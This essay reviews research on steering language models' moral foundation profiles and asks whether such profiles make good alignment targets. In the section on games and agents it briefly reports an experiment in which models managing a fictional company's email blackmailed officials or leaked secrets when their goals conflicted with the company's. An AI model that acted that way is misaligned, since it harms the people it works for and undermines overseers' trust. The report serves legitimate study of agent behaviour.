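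Steering failed to produce the expected political result. Yu and colleagues attribute this to noise from relying on a single item and to post-training that discourages models from stating a political position. Post-training could explain why four instruct models' answers didn't move at all, but not why six models moved toward *conservative* when steered toward care, because four of those six are base models. Noise isn't a convincing explanation either, because the readings involve no sampling, although quirks in the item's wording may have affected the answers. Yu and colleagues write in the main text that steering recovers the known link between binding foundations and conservatism, but finding it in four of 14 models doesn't support that claim.

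Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, in *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found a similar limit with a different moral vector, which contrasts duty-based with consequence-based reasoning. The vector shifted Mistral-7B's answers to moral reasoning questions as intended, but the effect didn't transfer to either of two political questionnaires. In Gemma-2-9B, it had no effect even on the moral questions. Emotion vectors did shift Mistral's answers on individual policies, with positive emotions moving them left and negative ones right, but the ranking of political parties by how well they matched those answers remained stable under all 84 steering conditions.

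All of these tests also measure answers to survey questions, so a vector that transfers from one questionnaire to another may still have no effect on how a model judges an actual case.

### Endorsing a principle and applying it

In 2024, Nunes and colleagues tested whether language models' answers on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire match their decisions in concrete moral cases. They called the mismatch moral hypocrisy, as when a person strongly agrees that cruelty is wrong but doesn't object to a cruel act. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of models, cites this work in warning that good results on moral tests don't imply stable moral beliefs or fitness for ethical decisions.

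*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) is a newer test that uses Schwartz's values instead of moral foundations. It compared the values that models reported on a 40-item questionnaire with the values behind their decisions in everyday scenarios. The average correlation was only 0.32, compared with 0.41 in people, so the gap isn't unique to models, and "hypocrisy" may be too strong a word for it. Squaring the correlations shows that reported values account for about 10 per cent of the variation in models and 17 per cent in people.

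The study also found that different models made almost identical decisions in the scenarios, while their questionnaire answers agreed somewhat less closely. Two models with different profiles may therefore act much the same, and steering that shifts a questionnaire score by half a point could leave most decisions unchanged. A persona or vector could also affect decisions directly, without going through whatever produces the questionnaire answers. Testing these possibilities requires measuring both questionnaire answers and decisions under the same steering.

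### Strengthening a foundation in someone else's text

Writing is a more natural task for a language model than rating statements, and moral emphasis can matter a lot in it. In *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) told 12 open models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters that a text contained a particular foundation, and asked them to make that foundation more or less prominent. Four of the models were "abliterated", meaning modified to remove the mechanism that makes them refuse requests. The texts were tweets, Reddit posts and news items that people had labelled with foundations. The models revised each text lightly, rewrote it more freely, or wrote a continuation.

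A classifier then scored every text from 0 to 1 on each foundation, before and after. If $s_i$ is the score for foundation $i$, the main measure is

$$\text{shift}=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left[\varphi(s_i^{\text{after}})-\varphi(s_i^{\text{before}})\right],\qquad \varphi(s)=s+\frac{0.5}{1+e^{-10(s-0.5)}}.$$

The fraction in $\varphi$ gives extra weight to changes around 0.5, the point at which the classifier counts a foundation as present. Averaged over the 12 models, the shifts were:

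| Task | No moral instruction | Strengthen the foundation | Weaken the foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise | +0.01 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Rewrite | +0.02 | +0.42 | −0.09 |
| Continue | +0.38 | +0.72 | +0.23 |

The models were much better at adding moral emphasis than at removing it. Two of them, EuroLLM and Aya, made texts slightly more moral when revising or rewriting them to weaken a foundation. Continuations became more moral even when the models weren't asked to make them so, and asking the models to weaken the foundation only made the increase smaller. When the models continued texts that people had labelled as non-moral, they tended to add authority and loyalty without being asked.

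Requests to strengthen one foundation affected others too. If one foundation alone rose from 0 to 1, the shift would be only 0.30. The named foundation was already present in these texts, so its score started at 0.5 or higher and could add at most 0.15 to the shift. All 12 models exceeded 0.15 when asked to strengthen a foundation, even in a light revision, so other foundations' scores must have risen too. A request for more loyalty apparently produced text that was more moralising in general. Steering vectors had a similar spillover, but here the models were explicitly told to change only one foundation.

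The classifier is a weakness of the experiment. Its labels fully matched the human labels on only 13 per cent of the texts that people had marked as moral. Greco and colleagues used only texts where the labels matched, but they had no such check on the edited versions. The models may have written in a style that the classifier mislabels.

Even with a perfect classifier, the study would show only that a model can change a text's moral content when asked, not that the model has a moral profile. A speechwriter can add patriotism to a speech without being patriotic. To test whether a profile carries over, researchers could give a model a loyalty persona or vector, ask it to revise a text using a prompt that doesn't mention morality, and check whether the revision expresses more loyalty. Plain revision barely changes the average moral score, so any effect of the steering should be easy to see.

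### Dilemmas in which the context changes

People with the same general principles can respond very differently when a stranger in a story becomes a relative. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested how much such details change a model's decision. Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, starts with 302 dilemmas in which a character can either follow a moral rule or break it. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. Sauter and Schirmer then changed one thing at a time, spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims family members.

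Twenty-two models answered the dilemmas 60 times each, in varying formats, and were scored on how often they chose to break the rule. In the original versions, 19 of the 22 usually followed it. When the context changed, nearly all the models broke the rule more often, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed the rules strictly in the original versions shifted about as much as the others.

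In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, context shifted people's decisions about as much as it shifted the models', but the types of context ranked differently. People responded most to family ties (12.2 points), then to suffering (10.5) and least to spelled-out benefits (8.3), whereas most models responded most to the benefits. A model that agreed with people more often on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily respond to context more like they did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with the human majority on only 35 per cent of the original dilemmas, but the effect of vivid suffering on its decisions had a correlation of 0.61 with the effect on people's. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct agreed on 45 per cent, but its correlation for suffering was slightly negative.

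This is a problem for profile matching. A questionnaire average, like the original dilemmas, records one general tendency. Two respondents could have the same loyalty score even if only one of them breaks rules for family.

Sauter and Schirmer then steered this sensitivity in one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each dilemma $i$, they subtracted the activation for the original version from the activation for the altered one, and averaged the differences with weights:

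$$\mathbf{v}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\left(\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{altered}}-\mathbf{h}_i^{\text{original}}\right)}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\max\left(0,\;P_i^{\text{altered}}-P_i^{\text{original}}\right)$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability that the model breaks the rule. If a family tie raises it from 0.2 to 0.5, the dilemma gets a weight of 0.3. If the tie makes no difference, its weight is 0. After adding the vector, the researchers rescaled the activation to its original length.

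On 32 dilemmas not used to build the vector, pushing along the vector made the model more sensitive to context, and pushing against it made the model less sensitive. The strongest push increased sensitivity more than an instruction in the system prompt did for all three kinds of context. The instruction was better at suppressing sensitivity only when the context explicitly stated benefits. Steering lowered scores on tests of knowledge, language and ethics by 1 to 3 percentage points.

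This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire shift, because the vector changed decisions in cases it wasn't built from. It is less clear what the vector changed in the model. The strongest negative pushes did more than make the model ignore the new context, which would have left the shift at zero. They took the shift below zero, so the model became less willing to break the rule than it had been without the context. The weights favour dilemmas where the model moved toward rule-breaking, so the vector may partly represent a general readiness to break rules. The setting is also narrow, because the model chooses between two options in a single turn, while a real adviser could ask a question or propose a compromise.

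The study didn't use foundation vectors, but it could easily be combined with the work of Yu and colleagues, who did. They also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so both sets of vectors exist for the same model. If their loyalty vector represents loyalty, adding it should increase the weight the model gives to family ties in these dilemmas, but not to suffering or explicitly stated benefits.

### Games and agents

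Beyond dilemmas, the evidence comes from vectors for other traits. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered a model along an altruism vector in economic games, including the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money and the other has to accept it. Steering toward altruism made the model talk more generously and give away more. Steering away from altruism had weaker and less consistent effects. The paper suggests that selfishness may have its own direction and not simply be the reverse of altruism. Care is close to altruism, so a care vector might also make a model's behaviour more caring. But the symmetry of the MFQ-2 results, where scores fell about as steadily as they rose, may not hold for behaviour.

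An agent is a model that takes actions with tools, such as searching the web or running code, over several steps. Steering can change those actions a lot. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, the unsteered agent used 78 per cent of its tool calls to ask the user questions and never ran code. Steering with a vector for autonomy cut questions to 5 per cent of calls and raised running code to 48 per cent. A vector for deference also cut questions, to 16 per cent, and raised web searches from 22 to 63 per cent. A more deferential agent would presumably ask more questions, so the vector's label described the agent's behaviour poorly. A vector for the authority foundation could have a similarly misleading label, and a questionnaire wouldn't reveal it.

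Agents can also behave badly without any steering. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which models managed a fictional company's email. When the company's direction conflicted with their assigned goals, some models blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors. These models had done well on ordinary safety tests, so a high care score may not guarantee good behavior either.

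A brief search found no 2026 study that steers a model toward a foundation profile and then observes it as an agent, though such work may exist. Neither Andersen and Dichas nor Yu and colleagues tested their steered models as agents.

### Side effects on refusals, bias and persuasion

Yu and colleagues tested their steered models on exams but not for refusals, bias or toxicity, so a model could have become easier to misuse without anyone noticing. Hu and colleagues measured refusals but not the moral profile, so neither group has both measurements for the same steered model.

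Steering could make a model refuse more or fewer requests. A model pushed toward care might decline more requests as potentially harmful, including harmless questions about medicine. A model pushed toward authority might defer more to the law and refuse to help break it, or it might defer more to the user and refuse less. Bias is a concern mainly for loyalty, because loyalty in people involves favouring one's own group. A persona loyal to a particular nation could plausibly make a model less fair to foreigners, even if its fairness score didn't change.

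Persuasion may matter most in practice. Abdulhai and colleagues warn that political advertisers could use foundation prompts to write messages that suit each reader's moral outlook. The models in the editing study could already strengthen the moral tone of a text on request, and they refused only about 3 per cent of the requests that named a foundation. None of these studies measured whether such messages change anyone's mind. In the donation experiment, the model was the target of persuasion. A simple start would be to reverse the roles, with a steered model asking for the donation and human participants deciding whether to give.

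*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that how much a behaviour changes as a side effect depends largely on the behaviour itself. Whether it increases or decreases depends on how it interacts with the steered behaviour. If this holds for moral vectors, refusals that shift easily under one foundation vector will probably shift easily under the others, though not always in the same direction. A researcher could then use a few vectors to find the behaviours that shift easily and check those closely for every new profile, which would take less work than measuring every side effect of every vector.

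## Is a moral foundation profile a good alignment target?

An alignment target is whatever developers try to make a model conform to. A moral foundation profile could be a bad target for two unrelated reasons. It might be so easy to change that setting it has no lasting effect, and it might be the wrong thing to aim for even if developers could set it exactly and permanently.

### Does it matter that a profile shifts easily?

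Andersen and Dichas changed Gemma 4's profile by switching between two short personas, and the change was larger than the difference between the profiles of nearly any two Norwegians. If a company can set a profile with a few sentences in the system prompt, a user may be able to reset it with a few more. In that case, the company can't promise how its model will weigh care or loyalty, and such a promise is much of what people want from alignment.

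Steering vectors and fine-tuning are harder to undo than a prompted persona, because users of a hosted chatbot can't access its activations or weights. They can still ask the model to adopt a different persona. To test whether that persona overrides the steering, a researcher could steer a model toward authority, ask it to answer as a lifelong rebel, and measure its moral foundation scores. Even a persona in the system prompt has some protection, since companies usually train their models to prioritize that prompt over users' messages.

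Whether it matters that a profile is easy to shift depends on what the developer uses it for. A developer can't rely on a high care score as a safeguard against helping a stalker, because the stalker could describe a colder persona. But easy shifting isn't a problem if the profile is only a setting, like a chatbot's language, provided that something else stops the stalker.

A developer could try to fix the profile in place by rewarding the model for its questionnaire scores during training. The questionnaire would then no longer work as a test. Very different answers can also produce the same score. On the Norwegian scale, 1,666 different combinations of the six care answers add up to 27, which is close to the human mean. All of them would earn the same reward, and the easiest one to learn may change only how the model answers those six items.

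*Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of whether models follow an organisation's own way of making decisions, found that in one domain models reached similar accuracy even though their decision processes matched the organisation's to very different degrees. Checking only the outputs would have missed this difference. For moral foundations, a developer would need to test the model on new dilemmas and examine the reasons it gives, as well as its answers to the thirty familiar questionnaire items.

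### The case for an adjustable model

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that a model serving people with different values should be able to take on any of a range of perspectives. They call this steerable pluralism. Let $x$ be a request and $a$ an attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value. A model $M$ is steerably pluralistic over a set of attributes if, for every $a$ in the set, its answer $M(x,a)$ is consistent with $a$ or follows from it.

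By this standard, a model that can't be steered away from its default profile is faulty. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that many models skew toward male, white, American, liberal and wealthy views. A model that keeps returning to individual choice is less useful to a family that wants help planning a traditional funeral.

They also suggest how to score adjustability. Let $f$ be one way of weighing several objectives against each other, and let $M_f$ be the model after someone has steered it toward that weighing. The benchmark adds up how well the model does under all of them:

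$$\sum_{f} f(M_f)$$

Suppose a model is scored from 0 to 1 on two objectives, care and authority. One community weights care at .8 and authority at .2, and another reverses those weights. A model fixed at .9 on care and .3 on authority scores .78 with the first community and .42 with the second, or 1.20 in total. A model that can swap its two scores on request scores .78 with both, or 1.56 in total. The sum assumes that people can trade one value against another at some rate, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that many philosophers deny this.

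The definition also requires the steered model to reflect the group faithfully. A conservative persona shifted GPT-3's profile a long way but left it further from real conservatives than before. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering toward broad attributes can reduce people to a stereotype, and "conservative" and "Norwegian" are both very broad. So the pluralist reply answers the objection that profiles shift easily, but most of the steering experiments haven't tried to meet its standard.

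### What should stay fixed, and who should hold the control?

Sorensen and colleagues want models to be adjustable only "within an acceptable range", which would exclude attributes such as hate speech, but they don't otherwise define that range. A sensible limit would let models vary in how they express and weigh moral concerns, but not in what they will help someone do to another person.

Suppose a father asks a model for advice because his adult daughter wants to leave the family's religion. A model steered toward care and fairness might talk mostly about her freedom and her need for support. A model steered toward the binding foundations might talk about what parents and children owe each other and how to keep her close to the community. A decent person could give either kind of advice. If the father then asks for help hiding her passport, the model should refuse under either profile.

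This limit isn't morally neutral, because it protects an individual from her group and so builds a minimum of care and fairness into every profile. A strict defender of family authority could object. The best answer is that the minimum is small and people with very different outlooks accept it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that people support basic protection from violence and bodily interference for different reasons, some because they hold life sacred and others because such rights promote welfare.

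The remaining question is who sets the adjustable part. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) presents steerable pluralism as user sovereignty, with the model as a "steerable container" for values. Letting users set the values is attractive when they want advice about their own lives, but less so when a manager uses the model to rank job applicants, because the weight the manager gives to loyalty then affects other people.

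An organisation may have good reasons to choose a profile too. A religious school could want a tutor that speaks of duty and reverence, but its pupils should be able to find out that it chose this. Governments have a weaker claim than they may think, since Gabriel argues that ruling a territory doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide how people use AI there, and that oppressive practices can have wide public support. A reasonable division would let users adjust advice about their own affairs and let organisations set a default that they disclose, while neither could change the limits on conduct.

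Tailored persuasion gives control of the profile to the wrong person, the sender, and the reader doesn't know that anyone picked it. In the political advertising that Abdulhai and colleagues worry about, a campaign could give each reader a different moral argument for the same policy.

People have long fitted arguments to their audiences, often innocently. In *What Makes People Vote Republican?*, Haidt (2008) advised American Democrats to do this, suggesting, for instance, that environmental appeals might work better if they added hints of purity to the usual language of harm. But he was talking about public arguments, which opponents and journalists can hear and answer, whereas a model could write a million arguments in private.

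An assistant can use a user's moral profile to speak in familiar terms, but a campaign can use the same profile to choose the terms that will persuade that user. A fair test is whether the sender would be willing to tell readers how it chose their version of the message. Developers could write this test into the model's fixed limits, for example by having the model refuse to infer a reader's moral profile for a third party. This would be hard to enforce because a request for a patriotic version of a leaflet looks the same whoever will read it.

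### Does the theory say what is right?

Even if a developer could set a profile exactly and nobody could reset it, the developer would still need a reason to prefer one profile to another. Moral Foundations Theory doesn't supply one, because it only describes what people treat as moral. Gabriel applies the distinction between facts and values to AI, arguing that studying what people do or believe can't settle what we ought to do, because those people could be mistaken.

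The gap is easy to miss when the target is a number. Norwegians average 22.0 on authority, but it only follows that a model should score 22.0 if we also assume that a model ought to weigh authority as the people around it do. That premise may be defensible, since a company would need a strong justification for imposing its own moral weights on a whole country. But then the premise justifies the target, and the survey only supplies the number. The premise also needs exceptions, because otherwise it would imply that a model in a cruel society should be cruel.

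The most heated dispute about the theory concerns the binding foundations. Haidt and Graham (2007) argue in *When Morality Opposes Justice* that moral psychologists had defined morality so narrowly, as harm, rights and justice, that opposition to social justice programmes could only look like selfishness, fear or prejudice. They point to the Old Testament, the Koran, Confucius and most ethnographies of non-Western societies, which deal at length with loyalty, respect for elders, and rules about food and sex. They draw on the anthropologist Richard Shweder, who described one ethic that protects the choices of individuals, a second that protects the roles that hold a community together, and a third that protects the soul from degradation. Well-educated secular Westerners rely mostly on the first.

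Haidt's early interviews support the claim that many people's morality extends beyond harm. He asked 180 young adults and 180 eleven-year-olds in the United States and Brazil about stories of disgusting or disrespectful acts that hurt nobody, such as a woman cleaning her toilet with pieces of an old flag. Most participants called the acts wrong. Only students at the University of Pennsylvania consistently set aside their disgust and said the harmless acts were acceptable.

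Haidt therefore defines a moral system by its function, as any set of values, practices and institutions that restrains selfishness and makes social life possible. This makes loyalty, authority and purity moral concerns almost by definition, but calling them moral in this sense does not endorse them. A rigid caste system can restrain selfishness and hold a society together, and Haidt says that loyalty can lead to dangerous nationalism.

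Kugler, Jost and Noorbaloochi made the opposing case in 2014. They found that authoritarianism, roughly a preference for obedience and conformity, statistically accounted for the greater weight that conservatives give to the binding foundations. Weaker support for some groups dominating others accounted for the greater weight that liberals give to care and fairness. People who scored high on the binding foundations also tended to show more hostility to other groups and more support for discrimination. *Mapping the connections between politics and morality* (2013) had found a similar division, in which binding scores aligned with authoritarianism and a belief that the world is dangerous.

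Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues (2020), in *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition*, looked for the motives behind the scores. The table shows some correlations from their first study, of 225 students at New York University.

| | Care and fairness | Loyalty, authority and purity |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | .38 | .07 |
| Need for firm answers | .11 | .35 |
| Anxiety about death | .02 | .28 |

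Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues conclude that binding concerns come from needs to reduce uncertainty and threat, while care and fairness come from empathy. The pattern is clear, but the correlations are modest. A need for firm answers accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in binding scores in this sample. Talaifar and Swann (2019) argue that endorsement of the binding foundations depends on how closely people identify with their group, as well as on their politics. Scales for authoritarianism include questions about obedience and tradition, so they necessarily overlap somewhat with the authority foundation.

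The argument also has a philosophical gap, because we can't tell whether a concern is a good one from the motive behind it. A frightened person can still be right that a community needs loyalty. People can also go wrong through empathy, when they feel for the victim in front of them and forget the ones they can't see.

Developers can still use the critics' evidence to identify a side effect to test for. A developer who raises a model's loyalty score should check whether the model has become less fair to outsiders.

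### Five concerns, one, or six?

A target with five numbers also assumes that there are five things to set, but Schein and Gray argue that there is only one. In their theory of dyadic morality, people condemn an act because they perceive someone harming someone else, and loyalty, authority and purity are different contexts in which they perceive that harm.

Haidt's interviews show how hard it is to tell the two views apart. Many people who condemned a family for eating its dead dog said the meat would make the family sick. Haidt took such answers to be excuses invented after the fact, but on the harm-based view, people could have been sincerely reporting the harm they saw.

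Yu and colleagues present their steering vectors as support for the pluralist side, because the foundations correspond to separable directions inside language models. This support is weak because the loyalty and authority directions are nearly the same in their models. Directions can also differ because the subject matter differs. Stories about incest and treason use different words, even if readers condemn both for the harm they see in them.

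By contrast, the cross-cultural work of Atari and colleagues supports six concerns, splitting fairness into equality and proportionality. A person who scores 5 on equality and 2 on proportionality has the same average fairness score, 3.5, as someone with the scores reversed, but only the second person is likely to favour large bonuses for the best workers. A developer who sets a fairness target of 3.5 hasn't decided which of them the model should resemble. Atari and colleagues also have doubts about comparing raw scores between countries, which makes it risky to copy a target from one country's survey to another's.

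### The same profile, opposite verdicts

Even if everyone agreed on the five foundations and their weights, the weights wouldn't determine what to do. Suppose a bookkeeper at a nursing home discovers that the home has billed families for night staff who never worked, and her manager tells her to keep quiet. She asks two AI assistants with identical foundation profiles whether to report the home to the inspectors.

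The theory has no formula for turning a profile into a verdict, so we assume a simple one. Each assistant rates how strongly each foundation favours reporting, from −1 to +1, multiplies each rating by its own score for that foundation, and adds up the results.

| Foundation and score | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Care, 30 | +0.5: residents went without help at night | −0.3: nobody was in danger, and closure would uproot frail people |
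| Fairness, 30 | +0.2: families paid for nothing | +0.2: families paid for nothing |
| Loyalty, 24 | +0.5: she owes it to the residents | −0.5: she owes it to her colleagues |
| Authority, 24 | +0.5: the law comes first | −0.5: her manager comes first |
| Purity, 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +45 | −27 |

The first assistant tells her to report the home and the second tells her not to. They disagree about a fact, about whose loyalty counts and about which authority to obey. Each disagreement is worth 24 points, so any two are enough to reverse the first assistant's advice.

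A third assistant could share all of the first assistant's ratings and still advise silence. Suppose the bookkeeper had promised her manager to keep the accounts confidential, and this assistant treats promises as absolute. Its total is still +45, but it would advise silence whatever the total. A profile can't record that an assistant treats a concern as an absolute limit instead of weighing it against other concerns.

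More detailed questions would capture some of this. A questionnaire could ask separately about loyalty to colleagues, loyalty to clients, and promises. But every new distinction adds another number to the target, and a model can't learn from any questionnaire whether anyone was in danger at the nursing home.

### Whose average?

Developers who want a population's profile usually mean its average, which may not describe anyone in the population. If half a country scores 30 on authority and the other half scores 12, the mean is 21, a score that no citizen has. The Norwegian sample is much less divided, but its left-wing and right-wing voters do weigh the foundations differently, so a model at the national mean represents neither group.

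The average also depends on when the survey took place. Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues describe two nationally representative British samples, taken shortly before and shortly after the London bombings of July 2005. The later respondents cared more about loyalty and less about fairness. A model that matched the second sample would have kept those priorities for as long as it was in use. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the general point that when models are trained on human preferences, the training signal is fixed once the data is collected, while people keep changing.

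Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions of answers instead of averages. They compared several models' answers to survey questions with people's answers, before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the distance between Google's Gemma 7B and Japanese respondents rose from .33 to .51 after this training, and the distance from American respondents rose from .36 to .52. Nearly all the models moved away from the human distributions, so the usual training seems to narrow the range of views a model expresses.

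Matching the distribution of public opinion would be right for simulating a survey but odd for giving advice. If a fifth of the public held a harmful view, the model would give that view to a fifth of its users.

Another approach is to ask how acceptable each person finds the model's answers, and then decide how to combine their verdicts. If $j_i$ is person $i$'s satisfaction and $n$ is the number of people, Sorensen and colleagues give a family of rules for the combined score $w$. Each rule has its own value of $\alpha$ and can be written as

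$$w^{1-\alpha}=\frac{j_1^{1-\alpha}+j_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0 this is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ grows it gives more weight to whoever is least satisfied. (At 1, it is the geometric mean.) Suppose one way of answering satisfies nine people at .9 and a tenth at .1, while another satisfies all ten at .7. The first has the higher ordinary average, .82 to .70. With $\alpha$ at 2, the first falls to .50 and the second stays at .70. The choice of $\alpha$ is a moral decision about how much a majority may impose on a minority, and a developer who takes a plain average has made that decision implicitly.

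### Principles, roles and written rules

Gabriel would look for principles people can agree on instead of averaging their views. People hold reasonable but conflicting views about how to live, and encoding any single view would impose it on those who disagree. The principles could be ones that people could accept for different reasons, such as human rights, or ones they would choose without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. He thinks people choosing this way would probably want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose.

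In the nursing home case, a principle that protects people from serious harm would count in favour of reporting a real danger, however much weight anyone gives to loyalty. But widely accepted principles cover only part of life. Gabriel notes that rights against harm have broad support but give little guidance on which goals to pursue. Rights to goods such as health care give more, but with less support. He also cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that they converged on words like "fairness" without agreeing on what the words meant. On many everyday questions, a model could give different advice without violating any principle, so a foundation profile could still affect what it recommends.

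In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose aligning each system with the norms of its role. They observe that developers already do this implicitly. Annotators who compare two answers for helpfulness or harmlessness are judging them against a standard for assistants, with little regard to their own wishes. In the paper's view, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user values, doesn't pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer, leaves room for the user's values to change, and respects other people.

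An assistant like that would ask the bookkeeper what she knows about the missing night shifts, explain the legal protection for whistleblowers, and point out the possible danger to residents. It would refuse to help her falsify the accounts. How much the assistant itself values loyalty would matter much less than how much she does.

On the role-based view, a foundation profile is information for the assistant to learn about its user, rather than a target for the assistant itself.

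Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the norms, and argue that self-interested parties can agree on a limited set of constraints more easily than on a ranking of all outcomes. The weak point is that, in practice, the companies that build the models still write most of the norms.

Two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, publish theirs. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. Some rules hold whatever anyone asks, but developers and users can change various lower-ranked defaults. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company rewrote in January 2026, relies more on explaining its reasons and asking for good judgement, though it also lists a few things the model must never do. Both companies revise these documents, so the details may change. Neither document sets target scores for moral foundations.

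Unlike the five numbers in a moral foundation profile, a written rule can set an absolute limit, specify whose instructions take priority, and include a reason that critics can attack. But it also needs interpretation, and publishing it doesn't prove that the model follows it. For example, a specification could require even-handedness between moral outlooks while the model still favours one of them.

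### What a profile is still good for

A questionnaire can help find that kind of mismatch. Chen and colleagues, for example, could have given their models the MFQ-2 before and after training with little extra work. The questionnaire could also show whether an assistant leans toward different foundations in Arabic and English, or whether an update meant to reduce refusals also changed how the model rates authority.

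For this purpose, the developer only needs to notice a difference and find out where it came from, not decide which profile is correct. The readings are noisy, so before acting on a difference, they should check that it persists when the answer scale is reversed and the items are reworded. They also have to keep the items out of the training data and the reward.

If the authority score rises by four points between two versions of a model, the developer can give both versions the nursing home case and a few dozen similar cases, then compare the advice each gives.
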